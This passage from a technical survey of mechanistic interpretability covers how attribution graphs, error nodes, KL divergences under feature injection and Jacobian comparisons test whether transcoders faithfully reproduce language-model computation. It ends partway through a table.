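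A node's influence on the output is the combined strength of all paths from it to the output, where a path's strength is the product of the shares along it. If the matrix *A* holds the shares, with a row for each receiving node and a column for each source, the influences are the entries of

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

The powers of *A* count paths of one step, two steps, three steps and so on.

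The replacement score is the total influence of the token embeddings on the output. Every path traced back from the output ends at either an embedding or an error node, so the score is the share of influence that travels from the prompt to the output either directly or only through features. The completeness score is the average share of a node's direct input that does not come from error nodes, weighted by the node's influence.

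Consider a graph with one embedding, two features and one output token. The output itself has a weight of 1.

| Node | From embedding | From feature A | From feature B | From error nodes | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 90% | – | – | 10% | 0.5 |
| Feature B | 20% | 50% | – | 30% | 0.6 |
| Output | – | 20% | 60% | 20% | 1 |

Feature B supplies 60% of the output's input, so its influence is 0.6. Feature A supplies 20% directly and half of B's input, which gives 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. The embedding reaches the output through both features:

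$$\text{replacement score} = 0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.57$$

The remaining 0.43 starts at error nodes. For completeness, the non-error shares are 90%, 70% and 80%:

$$\text{completeness score} = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.7 + 1 \times 0.8}{0.5 + 0.6 + 1} \approx 0.80$$

Completeness is higher because it gives credit for explaining a node's immediate inputs even if the path later runs into an error node.

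Ameisen and colleagues compare the two kinds of transcoder, with 10 million features each, on a prompt that the 18-layer model completes with "telephone":

| Decomposition | Completeness score | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| CLT | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The completeness scores are nearly the same, so the two decompositions leave a similar share unexplained at each step. The large gap in replacement score probably comes from path length. If 80% of every node's input comes from sources other than error nodes, 64% of the influence remains after two steps and 41% after four. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with the per-layer transcoders. Raising each completeness score to the power of the path length gives 0.60 and 0.40, close to the reported replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37, although the scores and the path lengths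 come from different prompts.

The CLT's replacement score is therefore better mostly because its paths are shorter. Shorter paths help a reader of the graph, but a CLT may get them by skipping steps that the original model takes.

Both scores also depend on pruning. A full graph can have millions of arrows, so researchers usually keep only the most influential nodes and count the rest as error. For one prompt about an acronym, completeness was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 nodes (the default setting) and 0.58 with 27. A typical published graph is pruned, so it shows less of the computation than the unpruned graphs scored in the comparison of transcoders.

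A high score means that features account for most of the influence in the graph, but like a low reconstruction error, it doesn't show that they are the right features. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts these graphs, therefore treats them as hypotheses to test by intervention. Low scores are easier to interpret. Hanna and colleagues warn that when much of the flow starts at error nodes, the graph may miss important mechanisms.

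### An image model with and without error nodes

A recent test on an image generator shows how much difference error nodes make. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) trained transcoders for FLUX.1[schnell], a transformer that turns random noise into an image over four steps, guided by a text prompt. Its first 19 layers have separate MLPs for image and text. Mazur and colleagues replaced both MLPs in each of the first 16 layers with transcoders, 32 in all, and left the later layers unchanged.

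They first ran this replacement model without error nodes, using the transcoders at all four steps. Errors could build up across both layers and steps, because each step starts from the previous step's result. For 512 prompts, they compared the final latents, the compressed representations that a separate decoder turns into images, with those of the original model. The mean cosine similarity was 0.784 and the mean squared error was 0.479.

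They then built the error-corrected version, with frozen attention and normalisation, and used it at one step at a time:

| Substitution | Mean cosine similarity | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| No error nodes, all four steps | 0.784 | 0.479 |
| With error nodes, first step only | 0.985 | 0.025 |
| With error nodes, last step only | 1.000 | 0.00008 |

In exact arithmetic, the versions with error nodes would match the original perfectly. The small difference after the first step comes from rounding errors that the three remaining steps amplify. These two rows therefore test the software, and only the row without error nodes measures how faithfully the transcoders reproduce the model's outputs.

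By that measure the transcoders lose a lot, since a cosine similarity of 0.784 implies an error of at least 62% of the latent's length. The transcoders had looked more accurate individually. By the end of training, the image transcoders left 4% to 30% of the variance in their MLPs' outputs unexplained, and the text transcoders left about 1% or less.

Mazur and colleagues still consider the transcoders faithful enough for tracing circuits, because the images kept their overall composition, objects and style and differed mainly in textures, small objects and sharp edges. This is reasonable support for tracing circuits about what an image contains, but weaker support for tracing circuits about fine detail. The similarity score is also hard to judge without a baseline, such as the similarity between latents for two different prompts that start from the same noise.

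## KL divergence when features are injected

Error nodes make a local replacement model's outputs equal the original model's on any single prompt, however poor its features are, so the outputs can differ only when something is changed. Researchers therefore change features deliberately, for example by injecting one (adding its decoder vector to the model's activations), then run the rest of the model and examine the new output. A KL divergence can summarise the result in at least three ways, only one of which tests the decomposition.

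### Injecting a feature at one layer

For an SAE feature with decoder vector *d*, the program runs the original model up to the hook point, changes the activation *x_t* at a chosen token *t* to

$$x_t + s\,d$$

and runs the remaining layers normally. For a per-layer transcoder, it adds the vector to the MLP's output instead. The strength *s* has the same units as the feature's activation, so *s* = 5 adds what the feature would write with an activation of 5. Because the program changes the real activation and not a reconstruction, the decomposition's reconstruction error does not affect the output.

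Some programs instead set the feature's activation to a new value. In circuit-tracer, the library by Hanna and colleagues, a user specifies a layer, token position, feature and new activation, and gets back the resulting logits and feature activations. If the feature's activation is 3, setting it to 5 adds 2*d*, while injecting the feature with a strength of 5 adds 5*d*. Setting it to zero (ablation) removes the feature's contribution, and setting it to a negative value pushes the model's activation in the direction opposite to *d*.

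To replace one output word with another, researchers often inject a feature for the new word and suppress the features for the expected word. Jacopin sets the expected word's features to −*s* and adds a feature for the new word at +*s*. However, the expected word's features were all inactive at the token where this worked, so setting them to −*s* suppressed nothing and just added a second steering vector. This vector still contributed to the effect. In three tests on Qwen3 models, injecting the new word's feature alone gave 96%, about 33% and about 7% of the relative increase in that word's probability that the full intervention gave, although the probability stayed tiny in all three.

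### Injecting a cross-layer feature

Ameisen and colleagues warn that injecting a CLT feature by adding each of its decoder vectors as the model runs can count the feature's effect twice. Suppose a feature writes 1 unit to layer 2's MLP output and 0.8 units to layer 3's, and that in the original model, layer 3's MLP produces the 0.8 because of the 1 unit from layer 2. Adding the layer 2 vector then causes layer 3's MLP to produce 0.8 units, and adding the layer 3 vector brings the total to 1.6.

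They avoid this with constrained patching. The program first runs the model unchanged and saves every MLP output. To change a layer *l* feature's activation from *a* to *a*_new, it then fixes the MLP output of each layer *l'* in a chosen range at

$$y^{l'}_{\text{saved}} + (a_{\text{new}} - a)\,d^{\,l \to l'}$$

Layer 3 now writes 0.8 more than before, as intended, and the layers after the range run normally, but MLPs inside the range cannot respond to the change. A short range leaves out some of the feature's decoder vectors. If the range reached the last layer, every MLP output would be fixed in advance, so there would be no MLP response to test.

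Iterative patching instead recomputes the features inside the range so that they can respond to one another. This captures more of the feature's effect, but only as the CLT represents it, and errors can build up as the program repeatedly decodes and re-encodes the activations. Circuit-tracer uses iterative patching by default and also offers constrained patching.

Ameisen and colleagues also keep attention patterns at their saved values, because their graphs do the same. This can hide a feature's main effect. For the multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, they found features that seem to mark the correct answer. Activating these features at option C made Claude 3.5 Haiku answer "C", but the answer didn't change when they froze attention.

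### Three KL divergences

Let *P* be the original model's next-token distribution without an injection, and *P*_inj its distribution with one. A second program performing the same injection gives *P'*_inj. The decomposition predicts the distribution *R*_inj, for example through a local replacement model with the same injection.

| Name | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Effect KL | KL(*P* ‖ *P*_inj) | How much the injection changes the original model's output |
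| Implementation KL | KL(*P*_inj ‖ *P'*_inj) | How much the results of two programs differ |
| Prediction KL | KL(*P*_inj ‖ *R*_inj) | How far the predicted output is from the original model's actual output |

An invented example shows how independent these are. A model with a vocabulary of three words is about to answer "Paris", and a researcher injects a feature for "London". In one case, the injection has the effect the decomposition predicts. In the other, later layers cancel most of the effect, which the decomposition fails to predict. Each row lists the probabilities of "Paris", "London" and "Rome", in that order.

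| | Feature works as predicted | Later layers cancel the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Before injection, *P* | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 |
| After injection, *P*_inj | 0.10, 0.85, 0.05 | 0.85, 0.10, 0.05 |
| Second program, *P'*_inj | 0.101, 0.849, 0.05 | 0.85, 0.10, 0.05 |
| Prediction, *R*_inj | 0.12, 0.83, 0.05 | 0.10, 0.85, 0.05 |
| Effect KL (nats) | 1.84 | 0.017 |
| Implementation KL (nats) | 0.000006 | 0 |
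| Prediction KL (nats) | 0.002 | 1.6 |

The effect KL is large when the feature works as predicted, so a large value need not indicate a fault in the decomposition or the software. When later layers cancel the feature, the two programs match exactly and the output hardly changes, even though the decomposition is badly wrong about the model. A reader who saw only "KL under injection: 0.017" might conclude that the decomposition is accurate. Jacopin reports a KL of 0.070 but does not specify which two distributions it compares.

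An implementation KL near zero shows only that both programs made the same change and computed the same result. They would also match if the decoder vector were random. A large KL can come from a bug or from a difference in how the programs intervene. For example, one might add 5*d* while the other sets the activation to 5, or only one might freeze attention.

A small prediction KL does not by itself show that the decomposition predicts well, because a very weak injection leaves both distributions close to *P*. The simplest baseline is to predict no change, which gives a prediction KL of KL(*P*_inj ‖ *P*). In the example, this is 2.19 nats when the feature works and 0.021 nats when later layers cancel it. The decomposition's prediction KL is about a thousand times smaller than the baseline's in the first case and almost 80 times larger in the second.

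The prediction should also come from a model whose outputs match the original's before the injection. A replacement model without error nodes has different outputs, so its prediction KL would be above zero even at an injection strength of zero.

### How strength changes the result

For weak injections, the effect KL grows roughly with the square of the injection strength, just as KL grows roughly with the square of the error size for small reconstruction errors. The prediction KL usually grows the same way, so dividing it by the baseline's KL gives a score that changes little with strength in this range.

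At higher strengths, KL can keep rising long after the output has effectively changed. Suppose a word starts with a probability of 0.1%, and each unit of strength raises its logit by 1 and leaves the other logits unchanged:

| Strength | Probability of the word | Effect KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.0007 |
| 5 | 12.9% | 0.13 |
| 10 | 95.7% | 3.1 |
| 20 | 99.9998% | 13.1 |

Raising the injection strength from 10 to 20 makes little practical difference to the output, but the KL quadruples because the words that used to be likely become extremely unlikely. Reporting the target word's probability next to the KL keeps readers from mistaking the larger KL for a larger practical effect. It also shows whether the intended word became more likely, since other changes in the distribution can also produce a large KL.

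Logits do not keep rising like this in a real model, partly because later layers normalise the residual stream. Jacopin measured the probability of the injected word at eight strengths from 0.5 to 100. The best strength was 25 in both cases with a large effect, but it was 1 for one feature on Qwen3-0.6B, where the effect shrank steadily as strength increased. Testing only one strength would therefore have given a misleading comparison.

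The same strength can also produce very different changes in different models. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) steer models with the difference between the average activations for two kinds of text. They multiply this vector by 1.5, because a somewhat larger vector gave more consistent results and seemed to compensate for imprecise estimates. When Jacopin repeated their method, the vector's length before multiplication was 4.0 in Llama 3.2 1B and 116.1 in Gemma 2 2B. Reporting the added vector's length relative to the activation's would make strengths easier to compare.

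To change the model's output, Ameisen and colleagues frequently had to set features to negative multiples of their original values, and they often injected inactive features at well above their typical activations. They suspect this is because their interventions capture only part of each mechanism. For example, one step in completing an acronym involved a single feature that promoted words with a particular letter. Reversing its activation had little effect, but setting it to −5 times its original value changed the output. Their explanation is plausible when a concept is spread over many features, but such strong changes also push the model into states that it may never reach on ordinary text.

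### Raising a word's probability without using a feature of the model

The model's last matrix computes each token's logit as the dot product of the normalised residual stream with a vector for that token. Adding a vector in the direction for "piano" to the residual stream therefore raises the logit of "piano" directly, without any processing by later layers, even if the model never writes in that direction itself. A researcher could copy such a vector from the last matrix without training a decomposition.

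Jacopin searched for features whose decoder vectors pointed at particular words, then injected them. At the token where injection worked, the encoder gave every injected feature an activation of zero. The experiment shows that these vectors can steer the output, but not that the model was using those features there.

A feature's decoder vector can also promote words unrelated to the feature's normal role. Ameisen and colleagues describe a feature that clearly seems to promote "15", but whose most strongly promoted tokens also include "duty" and "gag". They believe this is harmless in normal use, because "duty" is very unlikely to be a plausible next word when the feature is active. But an injection can activate the feature where "duty" is plausible, and the effect KL would then include a change that the feature rarely causes naturally.

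Successful steering is weak evidence for a decomposition, because vectors that don't come from one can also steer a model. Maar and colleagues tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using vectors computed from average activations without a transcoder. Adding one of these vectors at a single token near the end of a line usually changed the rhyme of the next line. A decomposition therefore needs to predict more than that its vectors can change the output.

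### Controls

Injecting random vectors of the same length shows how much of the effect comes simply from disturbing the model. As in the tests of SAE errors, vectors drawn uniformly from all directions are an easy baseline to beat, and random features from the same decomposition are a harder one.

Jacopin used ten random vectors of equal length and ten random features from the same layer for each of three models. None of these 60 injections raised the target word's probability above 0.007%. But the random features might have been promoting other words, so Jacopin also measured the probability of the word that each one's decoder vector favoured most:

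| Model | Target word's probability with the chosen feature | Highest probability of a random feature's own word |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.48 | 0.0000036 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.85 | 0.0029 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.009 | 0.0023 |

The chosen features were clearly more effective than random ones in Gemma and Llama. In Qwen3-0.6B, the chosen feature was only four times as effective as the best random one, which is weak evidence that the effect is specific to that feature. Absolute probabilities also matter in these comparisons, because many random injections raised a common target word's probability by 10 to 200 times, but from a starting value near zero.

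When the injection was repeated at other token positions, the chosen features worked best at or next to the last token of the prompt. Random controls are needed here too, because random features also raised their own words most at the last token, in ten of ten cases for Gemma, nine for Llama and six for Qwen3. The last token's activation feeds directly into the next-token prediction, while a change at an earlier token can affect it only through attention. Most word-promoting vectors would therefore produce a sharp peak at the last token, so only the height of the peak is very informative about a particular feature.

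Testing a range of injection strengths helps avoid picking the one value at which a feature happens to look good. It also helps to test several features for the same word. In one case, Jacopin changed only the injected feature, and the relative increase in the word's probability went from 3.5 times to 33,860 times.

As another control, Jacopin ran the same code on Gemma after removing its learned structure, either by giving it random weights or by shuffling its trained weights. The largest increase in the target word's probability was 3.5-fold with random weights and 99-fold with shuffled weights, compared with about ten-million-fold in the trained model. The effect therefore depends on what the model learned and is not an artefact of the code, but this control cannot show that the model itself uses the feature.

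### Anthropic's perturbation tests

The published tests closest to a prediction KL come from Ameisen and colleagues' work on CLT graphs. Their case studies reversed the activations of groups of related features and checked whether the effects on other features and the output matched the graph. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, suppressing the features for a final digit of 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98. This fits a graph with separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a final digit of 9 should give 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but it gave 91.

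Part of this agreement is guaranteed because each arrow in the graph describes a linear effect. If an arrow runs from feature A to feature B, suppressing A with attention frozen will almost certainly reduce B by roughly the predicted amount. It is more informative to check whether the change in B then affects feature C and the output as predicted.

Three broader tests did not depend on chosen examples. In the first, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in turn on 20 prompts and measured the effect KL, the KL between the model's outputs with and without the ablation. A feature's influence in the graph predicted this KL better than its direct arrow to the output did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation. The indirect paths in the graph therefore carry information about the original model.

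The second test measured effects between features by again ablating every feature on 20 prompts, using constrained patching over three layers, and recording the relative change in the activations of later features. The Spearman correlation between these changes and the graph's predicted influence was 0.72. This is fairly strong, but Spearman correlation compares only rankings, so predictions that were all ten times too large would give the same correlation. The test also ignored the sign of each effect, and the near-guaranteed direct effects probably raised the correlation.

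The third test compared the size and direction of the effects. Ameisen and colleagues made the same change at one token in both the 18-layer model and its local replacement model, with attention frozen in both. The changes were random vectors, the encoder directions of features, or changes to features in earlier layers. They regard the last as the most realistic, because random vectors may fall in directions the model hardly uses and the replacement model is most sensitive to encoder directions. At each later layer, they subtracted the unchanged activations from the changed ones to get the actual effect in the 18-layer model and the predicted effect in the replacement model. They compared the two with cosine similarity and normalised squared error.

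One layer after the change, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 and the normalised squared error about 0.4. Predicting no effect would give an error of 1, so the replacement model predicted much of the response, but far from all of it. With a cosine similarity of 0.8, rescaling the prediction optimally would still leave an error of 0.36, so most of the error at this distance seems to come from the direction of the predicted effect rather than its size.

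Agreement got worse with every further layer. Errors in direction grew gradually, while errors in size became so large that Ameisen and colleagues call them catastrophic. They suspect the frozen normalisation is responsible. In the original model, a change that lengthens the residual stream vector also increases the number that each normalisation step divides by, which limits the effect on later layers. The local replacement model keeps dividing by the saved number, so its predicted effects can keep growing.

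Larger CLTs reconstruct activations better, but their predicted directions were slightly worse and their errors in magnitude grew more. Per-layer transcoders had similar cosine similarities to CLTs and a lower squared error one layer after the change, but in the largest per-layer transcoders, errors then built up slightly faster than in CLTs.

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this decline seems at odds with their successful case studies. The case studies were a much easier test because they changed several features at once, checked mainly whether effects went up or down, and used the range of layers with the largest effect. The graphs therefore seem fairly reliable for showing which features affect which others within a few layers, but much less reliable for predicting the size of an effect at the output.

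## Matching outputs through a different computation

A transcoder can reproduce an MLP's outputs by steps that the MLP does not take, just as two sorting programs can produce the same list by different algorithms. A decomposition is mechanistically faithful if it reaches its outputs by the same intermediate steps as the original model.

Olah (2025) explains in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* why matching outputs through a different computation matters more for transcoders than for SAEs. An SAE describes what an activation contains, and any accurate description in understandable features is valid, even if it makes the computation hard to follow. A transcoder also describes how the model gets from one activation to the next. If its mechanism differs from the model's, it may behave differently from the model on inputs unlike its training data.

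Bushnaq and colleagues turn the idea into a testable condition. A model needs only some of its components on any given input. They consider a decomposition mechanistically faithful if fully or partly removing any combination of the unneeded components leaves the output unchanged.

### The layer-by-layer argument

One reason to expect transcoders to be fairly faithful is that each one has to predict the true output of its layer after a single nonlinear step, which leaves little room for a different method. Olah compares this to forcing two sorting algorithms to have the same memory contents after every operation, which would probably make them the same algorithm.

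The argument assumes that the outputs match on all relevant inputs. In practice they match approximately, and only on text like the training data. The argument also assumes that the decomposition computes each step from the same input as the model. Per-layer transcoders do, because each reads its own MLP's input. But a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can reconstruct layer 10's output from features read at layer 1, without using anything that layers 2 to 9 computed.

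Finally, the argument assumes that there is essentially one way to take a single step. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested something close to this by training a new MLP to reproduce the outputs of one in Gemma 3 4B. The new MLP had the same architecture and number of neurons. It left only 2.3% of the variance unexplained, but just 72.6% of the original neurons had a close counterpart in it.

An MLP with fewer neurons can nearly reproduce the original's outputs using neurons that hardly match the original ones. Korznikov and colleagues trained an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate a sparse MLP with 8,192 neurons from their small language model. The normalised squared error was 7.8%, but a typical new neuron responded to a mixture of about 150 original ones.

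### A memorised data point

Olah's toy model shows a transcoder going wrong within a single layer. The original network computes the absolute value of each input coordinate, using two ReLU neurons per coordinate:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

Each coordinate is usually zero and otherwise random between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this network recovers its neurons almost exactly.

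Olah then repeats one input, *p* = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), many times in the training data. The transcoder learns an extra feature that detects *p* and writes *p*, with a scale λ and a threshold *b*:

$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

The original network has no such neuron and treats *p* like any other input, so the transcoder has memorised something that the network did not. Real language models do memorise some texts, and a feature like this would be correct in those cases.

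The extra feature lowers the sparsity penalty because it reduces the number of features active on *p* from three to one. If *p* makes up 5% of the data, this lowers average L0 by 0.1. Olah found that memorisation depends on the product of the amount of repetition and the strength of the sparsity penalty, so neither is enough alone. At 5% repetition, the extra feature had already appeared, and the ordinary features for the three coordinates had rotated so that they no longer responded to *p*.

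A simplified version with three non-negative coordinates shows what this does to other inputs. Suppose the memorising feature is ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ − 2), the feature for the first coordinate is ReLU(*x*₁ − 0.6*x*₂ − 0.6*x*₃), and the features for the other two coordinates follow the same pattern.

| Input | Original output | Transcoder output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
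| (0.5, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0, 0) |
| (0.6, 0.6, 0) | (0.6, 0.6, 0) | (0.24, 0.24, 0) |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0, 0) |

The transcoder is exact on the repeated point and on every input with one non-zero coordinate. It fails on other combinations of non-zero coordinates, but these are rare when most coordinates are zero, so its average error can still be low.

### Matching the Jacobian

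A layer's Jacobian at a given input is the matrix of derivatives of each output coordinate with respect to each input coordinate. In the simplified example, the two Jacobians at (1, 1, 1) are very different even though the outputs are equal:

$$J_{\text{original}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad J_{\text{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

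Raising the first coordinate slightly raises only the first output in the original network, but all three in the transcoder.

Olah argues that the Jacobian is a natural way to compare mechanisms. Comparing weights directly is awkward because reordering or rescaling neurons changes the weights but not the computation. In a ReLU layer, the Jacobian is the sum, over active neurons, of each neuron's output vector times its input vector. Neither reordering nor rescaling affects this sum.

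The proposed remedy is to add the squared difference between the two Jacobians to the training loss. Computing full Jacobians would be very expensive, but random vectors *v* with independent coordinates of mean 0 and variance 1 give the same value on average:

$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}}\|_F^2 = \mathbb{E}_v\,\|J_{\text{MLP}}\,v - J_{\text{TC}}\,v\|^2$$

This term removed the memorising feature in the toy model, although the features for the three repeated coordinates stayed slightly rotated.

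A transcoder can partly avoid the penalty by using features with large weights and very negative biases. These features are barely active, so an L1 penalty hardly affects them, but they contribute large derivatives. Olah found that a sparsity penalty closer to a count of active features helps.

A transcoder that matches the model's Jacobian perfectly may not be desirable. If a model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, the Jacobian will contain one strong component for the active feature and nine weak ones for the rest. A good transcoder should omit the weak ones. Olah describes all these results as preliminary, and the toy model cannot show how often real transcoders memorise.

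### Collapsing two steps into one

Cross-layer transcoders have an additional way to be unfaithful, because a feature can write directly to a layer far beyond the one it reads. A small constructed model shows how this can hide a step. It computes (*a* XOR *b*) AND (*c* XOR *d*), where each input is +1 or −1 and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. Its designers set the weights by hand. The first layer has four neurons, and the second has one:

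$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

If *a* and *b* differ, either *e* or *f* is 1, and likewise for the other pair. The final neuron is active only when the two values within each pair differ.

The designers trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. It reconstructed both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer features. Eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table, and four of them detected the input combinations for which the whole expression is true and wrote the final answer directly into the second layer. Per-layer transcoders also reconstructed both layers perfectly, but their second-layer feature read the intermediate results, as the model's own neuron does.

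Sparsity, measured by the number of active features, allows or even favors the shortcut because each XOR is true for half of the inputs, while the whole expression is true for a quarter.

| Decomposition | First-layer L0 | Second-layer L0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature per original neuron | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Final step moved into the first layer | 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 |
| One first-layer feature for each of the 12 inputs with a non-zero output | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

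Skipping the second step costs nothing, and a full lookup table is sparser than the true circuit. (The designers standardised the activations before training, so their CLT's counts were different, with about two active features per input.)

JumpReLU CLTs usually also penalise the size of the decoder vectors, but this does little to discourage shortcuts. The penalty uses the length of all of a feature's decoder vectors concatenated into one. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers therefore has a length of 2, while four separate features that each write one such vector have a total length of 4. A TopK CLT has no such penalty. In Zhuo and colleagues' version, which considers decoder size when ranking features, extra decoder vectors make a feature more likely to be selected.

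A lookup table is easy to build with 16 inputs and 32 features, but a shallow substitute for a deep computation usually needs many more features. Language models have too many possible inputs to list, so their CLTs may have to keep more of the model's actual steps.

### Evidence from language models

The same researchers trained CLTs and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 Small with 10,000 features per layer. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. The per-layer transcoders had a similar number of active features (L0) across layers, even though the researchers also trained all of their layers jointly.

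Zhuo and colleagues' larger CLT shows a weaker version of this pattern, in which early features are favoured but do not dominate. It activates an average of 13.8 features in layer 3, which is easy to reconstruct, and only 0.9 in the last of its 36 layers. They attribute the high early number to features being able to write to later layers with little penalty. But the maximum, 14.4, is at layer 16, and between layers 5 and 27 the number of active features mostly follows how hard each layer is to reconstruct (a correlation of 0.85).

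An L0 that varies across layers is also weak evidence of skipped steps. When several layers only strengthen the same feature, a CLT is meant to represent that feature once, which leaves few active features in late layers without hiding any computation.

Attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B show a larger difference. Across several dozen prompts, nearly all of the CLT's positive contributions to the top prediction came from its first two layers. With per-layer transcoders, the contributions built up steadily with depth. The two decompositions came from different teams, so differences in training could explain part of the difference.

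One case suggests that the choice of decomposition can change a researcher's conclusion. The MIT software licence contains the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell", and Gemma predicts "sell" with near certainty. The per-layer transcoders show a general group of features for lists of present-tense verbs combining with features for "sell". The verb features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing them changed the prediction to "selling". The CLT has no counterpart to this group, and its graph runs almost directly from the early layers to "sell", as if the model had memorised the phrase.

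The steering result supports the per-layer account, since the verb features affect the model on text it cannot have memorised. The result does not rule out the CLT's account of the original licence, because a model could use memorisation on the licence and general grammar elsewhere.

Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest, from indirect evidence in CLTs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, that cross-layer connections may not be faithful. Features that wrote more of their output to later layers had encoder directions that were less similar to those of any neuron in their own layer, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93. However, a feature that correctly summarises the computation of several layers might not resemble a single neuron either.

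One reader of the original write-up pointed out that a single layer can compute the Boolean function, and asked whether it matters that the CLT uses only one layer. The authors replied that a CLT is supposed to show how the original model solved the task, and the original model used two steps. The same reader thought the licence example showed only that a CLT had missed one feature. The authors agreed that it had, but argued that the training loss encourages such omissions.

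The authors had suggested penalizing the sum of the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors instead of their combined length, which would raise the penalty for writing to four layers from 2 to 4. A reader who had tried this on Qwen 3 models commented that it made little difference to how L0 varied across layers. The combined-length penalty is therefore probably not the main cause of the imbalance, though activating fewer features would still reduce the penalty.

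### Which transcoder features match the MLP's Jacobian

In their study of transcoders and pruned neurons, Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared Jacobians in real language models. They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder direction and decoder vector both have a cosine similarity above about 0.7 with those of the same MLP neuron. Neuron features are a small part of most dictionaries, but they often account for more than half of all feature activations in late layers.

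Each active feature contributes one matrix to the transcoder's Jacobian, its decoder vector times its encoder direction. Summing these for different groups of features shows which group resembles the MLP. The comparison treats each matrix as one long vector and takes the cosine similarity. For Gemma 3 4B, the approximate results were:

| Features included | Similarity to the MLP's Jacobian |
|---|---|
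| All active features | 0.3 |
| Neuron features only | 0.3 |
| All other features | 0.05 |

A similarity of 0.3 means even the best rescaling of the transcoder's Jacobian would account for only 9% of the squared size of the MLP's Jacobian. Almost all of this agreement comes from neuron features. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, the MLP's own most active neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders with the same number of active units.

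A transcoder with 50 active features cannot score 1, because its Jacobian is a sum of 50 rank-one matrices. Shabalin and Piotrowski calculated the best possible score for each L0, and the pruned neurons achieved most of that score. Sparsity alone therefore does not explain the transcoders' low scores.

The comparison puts features that group several neurons at a disadvantage. Suppose *m* neurons always fire together, with perpendicular input vectors and perpendicular output vectors. A single feature that reads and writes the sums of these vectors would summarise them well on real text, but its similarity to their combined Jacobian would be only 1/√*m*. This is 0.58 for three neurons, the same score as the memorising feature in the simplified example, and 0.32 for ten. The scores are low because the Jacobian covers every possible small change to the input, including changes that affect only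 one of the neurons, which might never occur in practice.

Some features outside the neuron group seem meaningful. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons with mixed meanings are active in layer 22. One of Shabalin and Piotrowski's transcoders has features in that layer that respond only to "red", and a weighted sum of four neurons' output vectors reproduces the decoder vector of one of these features with a cosine similarity of 0.85. The low score of features outside the neuron group is good evidence that they do not copy the MLP's parts one by one, but weaker evidence that they are arbitrary. However, many of them also fail to reappear when the transcoder is trained with a new seed.

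### The greater-than task

Researchers rarely know the real mechanism behind a language model's output, but they have studied a few such mechanisms closely without transcoders. In 2023, Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien worked out much of how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". They found MLP neurons that make years after the starting year more likely and earlier years less likely.

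Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* compares this account with a CLT. Goodfire trained a CLT with about 590,000 features on GPT-2 Small, built an attribution graph for the 1711 sentence and selected the most influential features. It then varied the starting year and measured how strongly each feature promoted every possible ending year.

The results partly agree. Several influential features in late layers promote large numbers, and many are most active just before the larger number in a sequence. But their dependence on the starting year is often different from that of the neurons:

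- One layer 8 feature favours ending years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even after 90.
- Another contributes only when the starting year is between 6 and 14, and a third only when it is exactly 11. These look more like entries in a lookup table than like a general comparison.
- A feature that promotes even numbers after odd ones is also active in phrases such as "pros and cons". The earlier account has no clear counterpart to it.

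The narrow features could come from the selection method rather than being another case of a CLT replacing a computation with a lookup table. Goodfire chose features from a single prompt with a starting year of 11, while the earlier study combined many prompts. Some features also behaved differently on ordinary text. For example, the feature that contributed only for a starting year of 11 was active before small numbers in many contexts.

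The measurement is also less suitable for CLTs than for neurons. It adds up a feature's decoder vectors for all layers and compares the sum with each year's output direction, which ignores how later layers process those vectors. Goodfire therefore shows that a CLT can find relevant features with much less manual work, but doesn't show whether GPT-2 uses them. A stronger test would suppress the known neurons and check whether the CLT predicts the change in the model's answers.

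### Tests that can reveal a different mechanism

The Boolean model makes it possible to compare three tests on a known error. Suppose a CLT represents the XOR results correctly but computes the final answer with four first-layer features, one for each choice of signs:

$$\text{ReLU}(\pm(a-b) \pm (c-d) - 3)$$

| Test | Original final value | CLT's final value |
|---|---|---|
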